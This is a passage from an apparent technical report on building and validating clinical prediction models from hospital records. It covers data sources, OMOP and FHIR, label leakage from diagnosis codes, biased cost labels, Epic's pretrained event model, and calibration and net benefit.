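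### What each source adds

| Source | What it adds | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Care at other hospitals and clinics | Long delays, billing codes and few measurements |
| Laboratory system | Measured results | Names and units that vary |
| Admission system | Arrivals, transfers and discharges | Transfers that staff enter early or late |
| Bedside devices | Frequent vital signs | Loose sensors and different recording intervals |

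One hospital's EHR covers only part of a patient's care, so claims data can fill in visits elsewhere. But the two sources are hard to combine. Users of *Ascent* (2026), an AI system for analyzing medical databases, often had to write separate definitions for claims and EHR data because the coding and available measurements differed. For example, if a developer defines diabetes by a blood sugar result in the EHR, most claims won't include that result.

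Admission data are usually the most current. In the UK, according to *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data*, staff record basic admission details almost immediately, while diagnosis codes in the same system often come much later. Admission data also determine which patients the model scores. At Michigan, developers identified past inpatients by a billing category called patient class. That category can change during a stay, so the live model used the hospital's current list of occupied beds instead.

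Bedside monitors can record vital signs continuously, so nobody has to wait for a nurse to type them in. They also record readings that a nurse would ignore. Some bladder catheters contain a thermometer, and if one slips out, the monitor may report a body temperature of 32°C. A patient whom doctors are deliberately cooling could really have that temperature, so a simple range check will not catch the error. Albu and colleagues suggest using the highest temperature in the past 24 hours, because few catheters stay out of place that long.

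### What FHIR and OMOP standardize

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard for exchanging health data between programs. For example, it specifies how a program requests a patient's laboratory results and where in the reply to find the value, unit and time. Hospitals generally use it to connect an EHR to a prediction service. FHIR does not make hospitals record the same data or enter it promptly. A valid FHIR message can also contain local codes, so two hospitals may use different codes for creatinine.

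OMOP (the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership common data model) standardizes research databases. It specifies tables such as PERSON, MEASUREMENT and DRUG_EXPOSURE, and a shared vocabulary for their contents, so a researcher can write one query and run it at several hospitals. But someone at each hospital still has to find every local item that belongs under a standard code. If the kidney ward records dialysis catheters in a separate program and that person does not know this, the OMOP database will lack those records but still be valid.

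OMOP also has no field for availability time, so a conversion can discard the information a developer needs to avoid backdating. Drug records can lose detail too. In a published OMOP version of the 100-patient sample, every drug record had the same type, so researchers could not tell drugs ordered by a doctor from drugs given by a nurse. Yang and colleagues kept both distinctions, but only 18.9% of their OMOP rows had a standard code, compared with 98.3% in the published version. Their version had about twice as many rows and left most intensive care chart items in their original codes. For a study across several hospitals, the published version might well be more useful.

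### Units, codes and missing values

A laboratory may report blood glucose in mmol/L or mg/dL. A normal result of 6 mmol/L is about 108 mg/dL, so if a program reads the 6 as mg/dL, the patient appears to have dangerously low blood sugar. Unit labels can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found a temperature column labeled Celsius whose values only made sense in Fahrenheit. Plotting each feature's monthly average can reveal a change of units as a sudden jump.

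Codes and names can also cause problems. Many hospitals do not use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests. Staff may also change a local name, say from "CVC" to "central venous catheter", and a program that looks only for the old name will find no catheters recorded after the change. Mapping items to very broad categories can hide the particular diagnosis that predicts the outcome.

Missing values usually get too little thought. Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, so a missing test can be a clue to the patient's condition. Nurses may also record less at weekends because fewer are working. Other values are lost during import. A result of ">7650" means that the level was too high for the test to measure, but a program that accepts only numbers will discard it. Keeping 7650 is better because it at least shows that the result was very high.

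Developers should also be careful when correcting errors by hand. If someone changes a temperature of 370 to 37.0 in the training data, the live model will still receive 370 the next time a nurse makes that mistake. Albu and colleagues recommend automatic rules that run on both the training data and the live data, such as treating an impossible temperature as missing and estimating it from earlier readings. If an error is rare and no simple rule can fix it, they would leave it alone.

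### Matching patients and protecting privacy

A patient may have one identification number in the intensive care software and another in the rest of the hospital. If a program links the wrong two numbers, one person's blood results end up in another person's history. Comparing the dates of birth on the two records catches many of these errors. Databases also contain fictitious patients, such as the "test patients" that staff use to try out new software. Engineers can usually remove them with a list of their known identification numbers, but a researcher who sees only anonymous data may not recognize them.

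Privacy controls can make these checks harder. Before researchers receive data, a hospital may replace the identification numbers and shift each patient's dates. The Crohn's disease patient in *ClinSeekAgent*, for instance, has a hospital stay dated 2129. Shifting preserves the order of events within a stay, but if each patient's dates move by a different amount, researchers can't work out how many patients were on the ward on a given day. If a model uses bed occupancy, the hospital has to calculate it before shifting the dates.

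A second advantage of calculating occupancy inside the hospital is that the live prediction service needs only one number, not the records of everyone on the ward. During development, researchers can check a cohort more thoroughly if they receive all admissions, but this weakens privacy because it gives them records of people whom the model will never score. Albu and colleagues favor sharing all admissions where an ethics committee approves it.

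### Automated data checks

The Data Quality Dashboard is the best-known tool for checking OMOP databases. It is part of a set of tools that run more than 3,500 checks for problems such as missing fields and implausible values (for example, a childhood disease in an adult). A database can pass these checks and still be wrong. If a program dates every laboratory result by when the sample was collected, the dates will all look reasonable, even though the results weren't available until later.

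To catch this kind of error, Yang and colleagues compare the finished data with the original records. They introduced 28 faults, and their 55 checks found all of them. Without the 21 checks that compare different stages of the conversion, the remaining 34 found only 13. The Data Quality Dashboard found five of the nine faults on which the team tested it. The same team chose the faults and wrote the checks, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, but the drop from 28 to 13 is good evidence that comparing stages helps.

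Another test is to process an old admission twice, first using the whole stay at once and then in steps, with only the data available at each prediction time. If the features differ, information from the future has leaked into the first run. People also need to look at the results. Users of *Ascent* found that queries with serious mistakes often ran without an error message. An unexpected zero or a nearly perfect match was often the clue that someone had chosen the wrong table or unit.

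### The Michigan infection study

Corbin and colleagues found that their blood test models were less accurate on live data, but they could not tell how much of the loss came from changes in patients and how much from the route the data took to reach the models. Ötles and colleagues found a way to separate these two causes for a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea and spreads in hospitals.

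The team trained the model, a logistic regression, on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, of which 1,589 (0.9%) included an infection. Its 8,070 yes-or-no features covered medications, laboratory results, ward locations and other data. In a silent trial from July 10, 2020 to June 30, 2021, the model calculated a daily risk for adult inpatients who stayed at least three days. The trial covered 26,864 stays, with 188 infections.

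The team compared these live results with results on warehouse data for the same months a year earlier. The performance gap is the difference:

total gap = performance on the earlier year's warehouse data − live performance

Two things changed between those measurements, the year and the data route. So after the trial, the team extracted the live year again, this time from the warehouse, for the same patients. That gave a third measurement in which only one of the two had changed:

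temporal part = earlier year, warehouse − live year, warehouse

infrastructure part = live year, warehouse − live year, live data

The temporal part measures temporal shift, a change in patients, diseases or clinical practice. The infrastructure part measures infrastructure shift, a difference caused by how programs extract and process the data. The two parts add up to the total gap because the middle measurement cancels out.

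| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020, warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–2021, warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–2021, live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

For AUROC, the total gap is 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011. The temporal part is 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005, so the live year was slightly easier to predict. The infrastructure part is 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016. If the team had compared only the first and last rows, they would have underestimated the loss from the data route, because the easier year offset part of it.

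These differences are small. The 95% confidence interval for the total gap, −0.033 to 0.056, includes zero, so the model may not have lost any accuracy. The infrastructure part was not statistically significant either. The live year fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the team thinks made the infections easier to predict, so the temporal part might differ in an ordinary year.

The Brier score shows the opposite pattern, as most of the loss came with the change of year. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for an infection and 0 otherwise. A predicted risk of 0.2 for a patient who stays free of infection adds (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 to the sum before averaging. Lower scores are better, so the gap is the later score minus the earlier one. From the rounded figures, the temporal part is 0.186 − 0.163 = 0.023 and the infrastructure part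 is 0.189 − 0.186 = 0.003. The team reports a total gap of 0.025, calculated before rounding, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.110.

Ötles and colleagues call the model's calibration fair, but the Brier scores suggest that its predicted risks were much too high, partly because the team used each patient's highest daily score. For comparison, a model that gave every patient a risk of 0.7%, the actual infection rate, would have a Brier score of about 0.007. The model could still rank patients, but its output was not reliable as a literal probability. At the team's alert threshold, PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, or from one infection in 28 flagged patients to one in 38.

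### What differed between the two routes

The team compared the live data with the warehouse for every feature on every patient-day. Of the 8,070 features, 6,178 (77%) differed at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days because of a problem with the admission data feed. Those failures affected the scores of a few patients. In 46 stays, the highest live score and the highest warehouse score differed by at least 0.5, and 41 of those stays included many days when the system was down.

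A feature's live and warehouse values can differ often without affecting the predictions much. To find the differences that mattered, the team ran a feature-swap test on data from July 10 to December 21. They replaced one group of live features with the warehouse values, kept everything else the same and recalculated the AUROC, which was 0.769 before the swap.

| Features taken from the warehouse | AUROC | Change |
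|---|---|---|
| Medications from earlier stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications from the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Ward locations | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Earlier diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

The largest change came from medications in earlier stays, even though those stays were over. The live system had to combine warehouse records with newer data that had not reached the warehouse yet. It also used patient class, which can change later, to decide which earlier visits counted as hospital stays. The team gave no confidence intervals for the swaps. With so few infections, the changes of a few thousandths could easily be due to chance, so medication history is the only group that clearly deserved an engineer's attention first.

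The route by which data reached the model made a small difference to accuracy at Michigan, but in London it changed which model looked better. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed*, built two models to forecast how many planned surgery patients would need intensive care. One used routine clinical data, and the other also used information from booking and pre-surgery assessment forms. On past data, the model with the added information had the smaller typical error at the main site (0.98 beds, against 1.10). On live data the day before surgery, the model using only routine data did better (1.28 beds, against 1.37).

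Incomplete forms explain at least part of the reversal. The forms were 85–95% complete in the past data but only 45–55% complete in the live data, because staff filled in many of them later. The live test lasted three weeks and covered 710 operations, too few for the team to calculate confidence intervals for these errors, but the difference in completeness is large enough to be convincing without them.

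### Fixes

Ötles and colleagues propose different remedies for two kinds of fault. Some differences came from the live programs. For instance, the EHR sent the same ward locations down both routes, but the two routes converted them differently. Engineers can fix this by using the same conversion code for both routes.

Other differences arise because staff keep changing the record. Doctors often cancel or alter medication orders, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal may appear up to a day after the result. The team recommends relying less on entries that change, and it replaced medication orders with records of the doses nurses gave. The model receives these records later than it would receive orders, but they are more likely to match the warehouse.

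A database that keeps all its earlier versions would be a more complete solution, because developers could see exactly what it contained at any past time. Ötles and colleagues point to a system that Netflix built for this purpose. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) also recommends freezing the information visible at the time of each prediction. Most EHRs do not keep a full history of changes, so for now Ötles and colleagues advise hospitals to test each model thoroughly on live data and trace any loss of accuracy to its source.

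## Defining the patients, the outcome and the inputs

A clinical question such as "Which ward patients are getting worse?" is too vague to train a model on. Developers have to turn it into a training table, in which each row describes one patient at one moment and ends with the label. Before they do, they can check whether a suitable model already exists. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 900 published models for breast cancer decisions alone, and advises building a new model only if no existing one will work in the intended setting.

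For the hourly deterioration score, the developers need to decide:

- The prediction time: every hour, on the hour, while the patient is on an ordinary ward.
- The look-back window, which is how far back the features may reach: here, 24 hours for vital signs and blood results, and five years for earlier diagnoses.
- The prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the label looks: here, 24 hours.
- The exclusions: patients whom the model should not score, such as those receiving only comfort care.

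For a prediction at time τ with horizon H, the label is:

y(τ) = 1 if τ < t_event ≤ τ + H, and 0 otherwise

Here t_event is the time when the patient dies or goes to intensive care. The features come only from entries in the look-back window that the model could have read by τ. Exclusions must also use only information available by τ. For example, Albu and colleagues warn against excluding patients who died, because nobody knows at τ which patients will die.

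### One patient's timeline

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who comes in with unexplained abdominal pain, is diagnosed with appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and several days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. In this report's version, which adds invented times, the patient reaches the ward at 15:00 on Monday. The table shows what the model may use at 09:00 on Tuesday.

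| Entry | Event time | Availability time | Allowed as a feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes code from an earlier stay | Two years ago | Two years ago | Yes |
| Blood pressure in the emergency department | Monday 08:30 | Monday 08:35 | No, older than 24 hours |
| Reason for admission: abdominal pain | Monday 15:00 | Monday 15:00 | Yes |
| Blood culture (a test for bacteria) | Tuesday 07:00 | Wednesday 10:00 | Only the fact that a nurse took the sample |
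| Heart rate | Tuesday 08:00 | Tuesday 08:10 | Yes |
| Scan showing appendicitis | Tuesday 11:00 | Tuesday 12:00 | No |
| Transfer to intensive care | Wednesday 02:00 | Wednesday 02:00 | No, used for the label |
| Codes for septic shock and cardiac arrest | During the stay | After the patient's death | No |

The transfer happens 17 hours after the prediction, so the label for this row is 1. The patient's stay on the ward produces 35 rows, from 15:00 on Monday to 01:00 on Wednesday. The first 11 have the label 0, because the transfer is still more than 24 hours away, and the other 24 have the label 1. The rows stop at the transfer because the model should not learn from data recorded after it.

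The last few rows are less useful than they look, because by 01:00 on Wednesday the ward staff may already be arranging an intensive care bed and would learn nothing new from a high score. Albu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death at the moment doctors disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to stop treatment. They suggest that a mortality model could also count contact with palliative care as the outcome, which moves the event earlier. For the deterioration score, developers could report accuracy separately for predictions made at least six hours before the transfer.

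### Selecting patients from past and live data

A past record includes what staff learned by the end of the stay, so developers can easily select patients using facts that a live system will not have. Suppose a hospital wants a model for heart patients that runs from admission. If the developers select past patients by their discharge codes, they will include people who arrived short of breath and whose heart failure took doctors three days to diagnose. The live system can't identify such people as heart patients on the first day.

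Albu and colleagues suggest selecting patients by the reason for admission or by codes from earlier stays. Developers could also start the predictions when a patient reaches the cardiology ward. Each option gives a different cohort, so developers have to choose one before measuring accuracy.

Models that predict catheter infections have a similar problem. Billing records may show when a doctor inserted and removed a catheter, but staff sometimes enter these procedures at the end of the stay, so a live system has to rely on the nurses' regular catheter checks instead. Nurses may record fewer checks at weekends, which can make one catheter look like two with a gap between them.

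Selection can also remove difficult cases from a test. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model from the EHR vendor Epic forecasts the number of hospital visits in the coming year. The test included only patients who had another visit more than a year after the prediction. This excluded everyone who died or moved away during that year, whom a live system cannot leave out. The readmission test excluded patients who came back within a day, because many of these returns were transfers or clerical errors. That is a reasonable way to clean the label, but a live model will still score these patients at discharge.

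### Sepsis by billing code and by clinical criteria

A model learns to predict its label, even if the label is a poor measure of what the hospital cares about. Developers can define sepsis, for example, in very different ways. They can look for sepsis among the billing codes that the hospital assigns after discharge, or apply clinical criteria to the patient's measurements and treatments. Under the 2016 Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and a score of organ function worsens by at least two points. Researchers usually infer that doctors suspected an infection if an antibiotic and a culture were ordered close together.

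| | Billing codes | Clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Time of onset | Usually unknown | Calculated from the record |
| Cases missed | Coder left out the code | No culture, antibiotic or blood results |
| False cases | Doctors considered sepsis but ruled it out | Another illness damaged the organs |
| What can change the rate | Payment and coding rules | Testing and prescribing habits |
| Work for developers | A list of codes | A program that combines several data sources |

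Billing codes are a bad choice for an hourly sepsis alert because they don't give a time of onset, so the developers can't tell which rows came before the sepsis and which came after. Codes are more suitable for outcomes that develop over years, but a single code may only mean that a doctor ordered a test to rule the disease out. For chronic diseases, Waxler and colleagues therefore required a code from at least two outpatient visits, or from one hospital, emergency or urgent care visit.

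Labels based on clinical criteria can also be unreliable. If no doctor suspected a patient's infection, the patient probably had no culture and gets the label 0, even though an alert would have helped this patient most. Albu and colleagues add that official definitions are long and complicated, so two programmers working from the same document may label patients differently. When a hospital tests a vendor's product, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, against the hospital's own definition, any shortfall in performance may come partly from the difference in definitions.

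Labels that staff record during the stay depend on which patients they check. A hospital might check every surgical patient for delirium but others only occasionally. A model trained on these records would exaggerate the effect of surgery, because many delirium cases on other wards would be labeled 0. Experts can review the charts and correct the labels, but this takes a lot of time, and they would need to repeat the review after release to measure the model's accuracy in the same way.

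### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a well-known case of a badly chosen label. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a convenient label because every insurer records it and care for sick people generally costs more.

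Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on other patients who were equally ill. Suppose two people have the same poorly controlled diabetes. One sees a specialist every month, and their care costs $9,000 a year. The other can't get an appointment, and their care costs $3,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second person far below the first.

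Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is an estimate, not a result from a program that used a corrected algorithm.

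An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed this problem because it compares the predictions with the label the model was trained to predict, so a model that predicts cost well passes. To find the error, someone has to compare the scores with a separate measure of health, such as blood sugar or blood pressure, in each group of patients. Developers can make the same comparison before training, using the candidate label instead of the scores.

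### Diagnosis codes that reveal the outcome

Label leakage happens when the label is right, unlike in the cost example, but the features contain information from after the prediction time. Ramadan and colleagues showed how much diagnosis codes alone can inflate a model's accuracy. They used 422,534 admissions from the public MIMIC-IV database and trained three kinds of model to predict death in the hospital. The models received only the diagnosis codes from the same admission, without vital signs, blood results or medications.

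| Model | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.976 (0.973–0.980) |
| Random forest | 0.971 (0.967–0.974) |
| Gradient boosting | 0.973 (0.968–0.977) |

These results were better than those of published models that had used the same database and many more features, and the codes are the reason. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. If a patient's other codes implied a 2% risk of death, adding the palliative care code would raise the risk to 67%. The hospital finalizes these codes only after discharge, so a live model would never receive them in time.

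Some leaks are less obvious than brain death. A code for a superficial injury to the cornea was among the gradient boosting model's 20 most important features. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians tend to record such minor problems when a patient is fairly stable. If so, the code's importance mostly reflects how clinicians document care rather than the injury itself.

The team then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, starting with those with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome during the same admission. Of those 92, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as features, although the documentation for both databases warns against this.

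The review does not show how common the error is outside these two databases. Ramadan and colleagues suspect it is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, but they have no evidence for this. They also did not retrain the 37 models without the codes, so it is unknown how much accuracy each would lose. Some of the codes, such as those for diabetes, may describe conditions doctors already knew about at admission. Yang and colleagues' experiment with backdated diagnoses suggests the effect can be very large.

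A flag that marks a diagnosis as "present on admission" does not solve the problem, because coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes. Developers can use codes from earlier admissions, once billing disputes can no longer change them, or diagnoses from a problem list that shows when a doctor added each entry. Ramadan and colleagues also propose that every paper include a short variable-availability statement. It would give the source and timing assumptions for each class of variable and explain how they fit the intended use. For the deterioration score, it might look like this:

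| Variable class | Source | Timing assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Nurses' entries in the EHR | Available from the time of entry |
| Blood results | Laboratory system | Available from the time of the result |
| Earlier diagnoses | Codes from previous stays | Available once the hospital has finalized them |
| Current diagnoses | Not used | Coders finish them after discharge |

A statement like this takes almost no effort to write, and engineers can use it as a checklist when they later connect the model to live data. It won't reveal whether a developer has misunderstood a timestamp, so someone who knows the hospital's systems should read it too.

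### Splitting the data

To estimate accuracy on new patients, developers set aside some of the data for testing. If they split the table at random by row, some of the appendicitis patient's 35 rows will end up in the training set and others in the test set. Neighboring rows are almost identical, so the model could do well on the test simply by recognizing the patient. All of a patient's rows therefore need to be in the same set.

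A split by date is closer to live use, in which a model trained on past patients scores future ones. Ramadan and colleagues put the earliest 70% of admissions in the training set, the next 10% in a set for adjusting the models and the last 20% in the test set. They then removed from the later sets any patients who also appeared in the training set. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorizing individual patients, but it also removes many frequently hospitalized patients, whom a live model would regularly have to score. Developers could report results both with and without these patients.

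Developers should split the data before any other processing. If they fill in missing creatinine values with an average from the whole table, information from the test patients gets into the training data.

Many developers also rebalance the training data when the outcome is rare. With 200 deteriorations in 10,000 admissions, they might keep those 200 admissions and only 200 of the others. A model trained on this sample will predict an average risk of about 50%, although the real rate is 2%. Collins and colleagues advise against rebalancing because it makes the data unrepresentative and rare outcomes are not a problem in themselves.

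Adding extra cases to a test set is less risky if the evaluators correct for it. Waxler and colleagues added extra cases of rare diseases, then weighted each patient to restore the true rate. If a disease affects 1% of patients but 10% of the enlarged test set, each patient with the disease gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1, and each patient without it gets a weight of 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

### Simple models, complex models and treatments

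A complex model can learn that a fast heart rate matters more in an older patient without a developer specifying this, but it usually needs more data to do so. Collins and colleagues point out that formulas exist for the minimum sample size of a regression model, while developers of most other models have to train on increasingly large samples until accuracy stops improving.

Few methods outperform gradient boosting when there is enough data. Waxler and colleagues trained single-purpose models on up to five million patient histories per task. Gradient boosting consistently did better than logistic regression and generally did better than a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models), despite needing less computing power than the transformer. A hospital with only a few thousand admissions may do just as well with regression.

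After release, the number of features may matter more than the type of formula. The Michigan infection model used a simple formula, but engineers had to supply it with thousands of features from live data. A model with 20 features that is nearly as accurate will be much easier to connect and monitor.

Treatments need special care as inputs. An order for oxygen or antibiotics can predict deterioration well because it shows that a doctor is already worried, but the score then rises after the doctor has acted, when an alert is least useful. Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safe. If patients with very low blood pressure always receive fluids quickly and recover, the model may learn that low blood pressure carries little risk, which is true only while staff keep treating it quickly. The distortion can grow if developers retrain the model on patients whom its own alerts helped.

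Leaving treatments out does not remove this effect, because the outcomes in the training data still depend on the care that patients received. The score estimates what will happen under the hospital's usual care, not what would happen if a doctor withheld a drug or started a new one.

### Models pretrained on millions of records

The methods above require a new training table and a new model for each new outcome. Epic is trying to replace much of this work with one large model trained on Cosmos, a collection of de-identified records from health systems that use its software. Waxler and colleagues, most of whom work at Epic, trained the first version on the records of 118 million patients. Epic called the model Comet and later renamed it Curiosity.

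The model works much like a language model, but with medical events in place of words. A program converts each patient's history into a sequence of codes for visits, diagnoses, drug orders, laboratory results and the time between them. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next event. To make a prediction for a new patient, it reads the patient's history and generates many possible futures, one event at a time. The estimated risk is the share of futures in which the outcome happens:

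risk = futures with the outcome in time / (futures with the outcome in time + futures that reach the end of the window without it)

Suppose the model generates 60 futures for a patient leaving the hospital. In nine of them the patient is readmitted within 30 days, in 48 the patient reaches day 30 without a readmission, and three stop too early to count. The estimated risk is 9 / 57, or 16%. Researchers can use the same 60 futures to estimate other risks, such as that of an emergency department visit. They call these predictions zero-shot because nobody trained the model on the particular outcome.

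Rare outcomes are difficult to estimate with this method. With 60 futures, the lowest risk above zero that it can estimate is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, and each of the new diseases that Waxler and colleagues tried to predict affected fewer than 1.5% of patients. In *EveryQuery*, Chandak, Kondas and colleagues also criticize the amount of computation needed to generate so many futures. Their pretrained model takes an outcome code and a time window as input and estimates the risk directly, without generating futures.

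Waxler and colleagues' largest model matched or beat single-purpose models on most of 78 tasks. For 30-day readmission, its AUROC was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best single-purpose model. But its AUROC was lower on every diagnosis task for patients with high cholesterol, and on five of six tasks that involved a new disease.

The single-purpose models may have been weaker than ones a hospital would build. The gradient boosting models received only a count of each code in the patient's history. All laboratory tests shared the same codes for "high" and "low" results, so the counts did not show whether a high result was for creatinine or sodium. A model with a separate feature for the latest creatinine result might have narrowed the gap.

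The test patients were a random 10% of the cohort, so their records covered the same years as the training data. The results therefore don't show how well the model predicts in later years. Most past patients at hospitals that contribute to Cosmos may have been in the training data. These hospitals would have to exclude those patients from a local test or use only admissions after April 2025, when the training data end.

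### The 2026 version and the work that remains

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor that also covers children. Several of the changes deal with timing. The first version placed laboratory results at the time staff collected the sample, so a history cut off between collection and result could include a value that nobody had seen yet. The new version puts a marker at the time of collection and the value at the time of the result. On Tuesday morning, the appendicitis patient's history would show that a nurse had taken a blood culture, but not the result.

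The first version also used the main diagnosis to predict length of stay at admission, although doctors may not establish that diagnosis until later. The new version does not use it, but its average error for adults was still slightly smaller (2.77 days, compared with 2.85). Its AUROC for adult readmission was also higher (0.799, compared with 0.772).

*Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* reports a larger advantage over gradient boosting. The researchers tested Curiosity on 3,000 adults whom emergency departments treated for abdominal pain and sent home in 2022. None of these patients had been in the training data. Curiosity predicted return visits within 30 days that ended in admission with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.70 for gradient boosting.

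A hospital that uses a pretrained model no longer has to write features or train a model for every outcome, but it still has to choose the patients, the prediction time, the horizon and the definition of the outcome. Waxler and colleagues wrote these by hand for each task, including the diagnosis codes that defined each disease. The label problems also remain, because the model predicts what someone will enter in the record. If one group of patients has less access to care, the model will tend to generate futures with less care for them, much as the cost algorithm gave Black patients scores that were too low for their illness.

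The hospital also has to decide how to handle incomplete futures. In the length-of-stay tests, the Epic team discarded any future that reached the event limit before the patient went home. Long, complicated stays reached the limit most often, so discarding them may make the predicted stay too short.

The 2026 version also cannot replace the hourly deterioration score. Its only vital signs are blood pressure, height, weight and body mass index, and it keeps at most one value of each per six hours. It does not record heart rate, breathing rate or when nurses gave a drug.

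Some researchers also want to use such models to compare treatments, by adding a drug to the patient's record and generating the patient's possible futures again. *TWICE* (2026), which applies this idea to intensive care, describes it as a form of g-computation, a statistical method for estimating treatment effects. The method gives the right answer only if the record contains every important reason doctors chose one treatment over another, and records often omit some of these reasons. Nagarathnam and colleagues caution that predicting what follows a recorded change in treatment is different from estimating what the change caused.

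Bedi, Fries and Shah, in *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky*, recommend treating the output of these models as simulation instead of prediction. Their proposed checks include an audit for reliance on shortcuts such as discharge codes, a weakness Ramadan and colleagues found in much smaller models. Epic says it will evaluate Curiosity case by case before adding it to daily work. In August 2026, 20 healthcare organizations were validating the model, and Epic planned to build it into its EHR in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

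## Testing accuracy before release

A model's measured accuracy depends on whose records are used to test it. Developers usually start with patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, because they already have those records. A good result on these records doesn't show how accurate the model will be next year or at another hospital, so both need further tests.

| Test | Patients | What a good result establishes |
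|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Same hospital and period as the training data | The model has not simply memorized chance patterns |
| Temporal validation | Same hospital, later period | Accuracy has survived recent changes in patients and practice |
| External validation | Other hospitals | The model also works with different patients, staff and record-keeping |

Collins and colleagues recommend bootstrapping or cross-validation for internal validation. Suppose the deterioration model has an AUROC of 0.85 on its own training data. To bootstrap, the developers draw a random sample of the same size from the training patients, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all. They train a new model on this sample, then measure its AUROC on the sample and on the original data. They repeat this several hundred times. If the AUROC is on average 0.03 lower on the original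 data, they subtract 0.03 from 0.85 and report 0.82. In cross-validation, they divide the patients into groups, for example ten, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every group.

Both methods detect overfitting, in which a model relies on patterns that exist in the training data only by chance. They cannot detect label leakage, because the test patients' records contain the same leaked information.

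Developers with data from several hospitals can also train the model on all but one hospital, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. Collins and colleagues call this internal-external validation. The spread of the results is an early sign of how much accuracy will vary after release.

### Reading a calibration plot

AUROC measures only ranking, so evaluators check the predicted risks themselves with a calibration plot. They sort the test patients by predicted risk and divide them into groups, often ten. For each group, they plot the average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who had the event on the vertical axis. If the predictions are right, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model overestimated the risk, for example by predicting 20% for a group in which 10% deteriorated.

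Points at the high end of a calibration plot are often unreliable because few patients have high scores. If 3 of 20 patients in a group deteriorate, the observed rate is 15%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

Two numbers summarize the plot. Both come from a logistic regression that relates the true risk to the predicted risk:

logit(true risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

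The calibration intercept is the value of a when evaluators fix b at 1. It shows whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, and its ideal value is 0. If a model gave every patient a 4% risk and only 2% deteriorated, the intercept would be about −0.7, meaning the true odds are about half the predicted odds.

The calibration slope is the value of b when the regression estimates both numbers, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, a common result of overfitting. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the model is right about patients with a 2% risk. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% then has a true risk of about 7%, and one with a predicted risk of 0.2% has a true risk of about 0.6%. The plot is still necessary because a model with an ideal intercept and slope can be wrong in the middle of the range.

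### Net benefit

To decide whether to switch an alert on, a hospital also needs to know how many unnecessary visits are worth making to find one deteriorating patient. The threshold implies an answer. If staff consider a visit just worthwhile at a risk of 10%, they accept nine unnecessary visits for each useful one. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to subtract the cost of false alerts from the value of true ones:

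net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p / (1 − p)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts, n the number of patients and p the threshold. The deterioration model gave 160 true and 980 false alerts among 10,000 admissions. With p = 0.10:

160 / 10,000 − (980 / 10,000) × (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.016 − 0.011 = 0.005

If staff treated everyone as high risk, they would find all 200 deteriorating patients but make 9,800 unnecessary visits, for a net benefit of −0.089. With no alert, the net benefit is 0. The alert's net benefit of 0.005 is therefore much better than visiting everyone and slightly better than doing nothing. It is equivalent to finding five deteriorating patients per 1,000 admissions with no false alerts. The hospital still has to judge whether that justifies the cost of running the model. The formula also assumes that visits help patients, which only a study of care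 can show.

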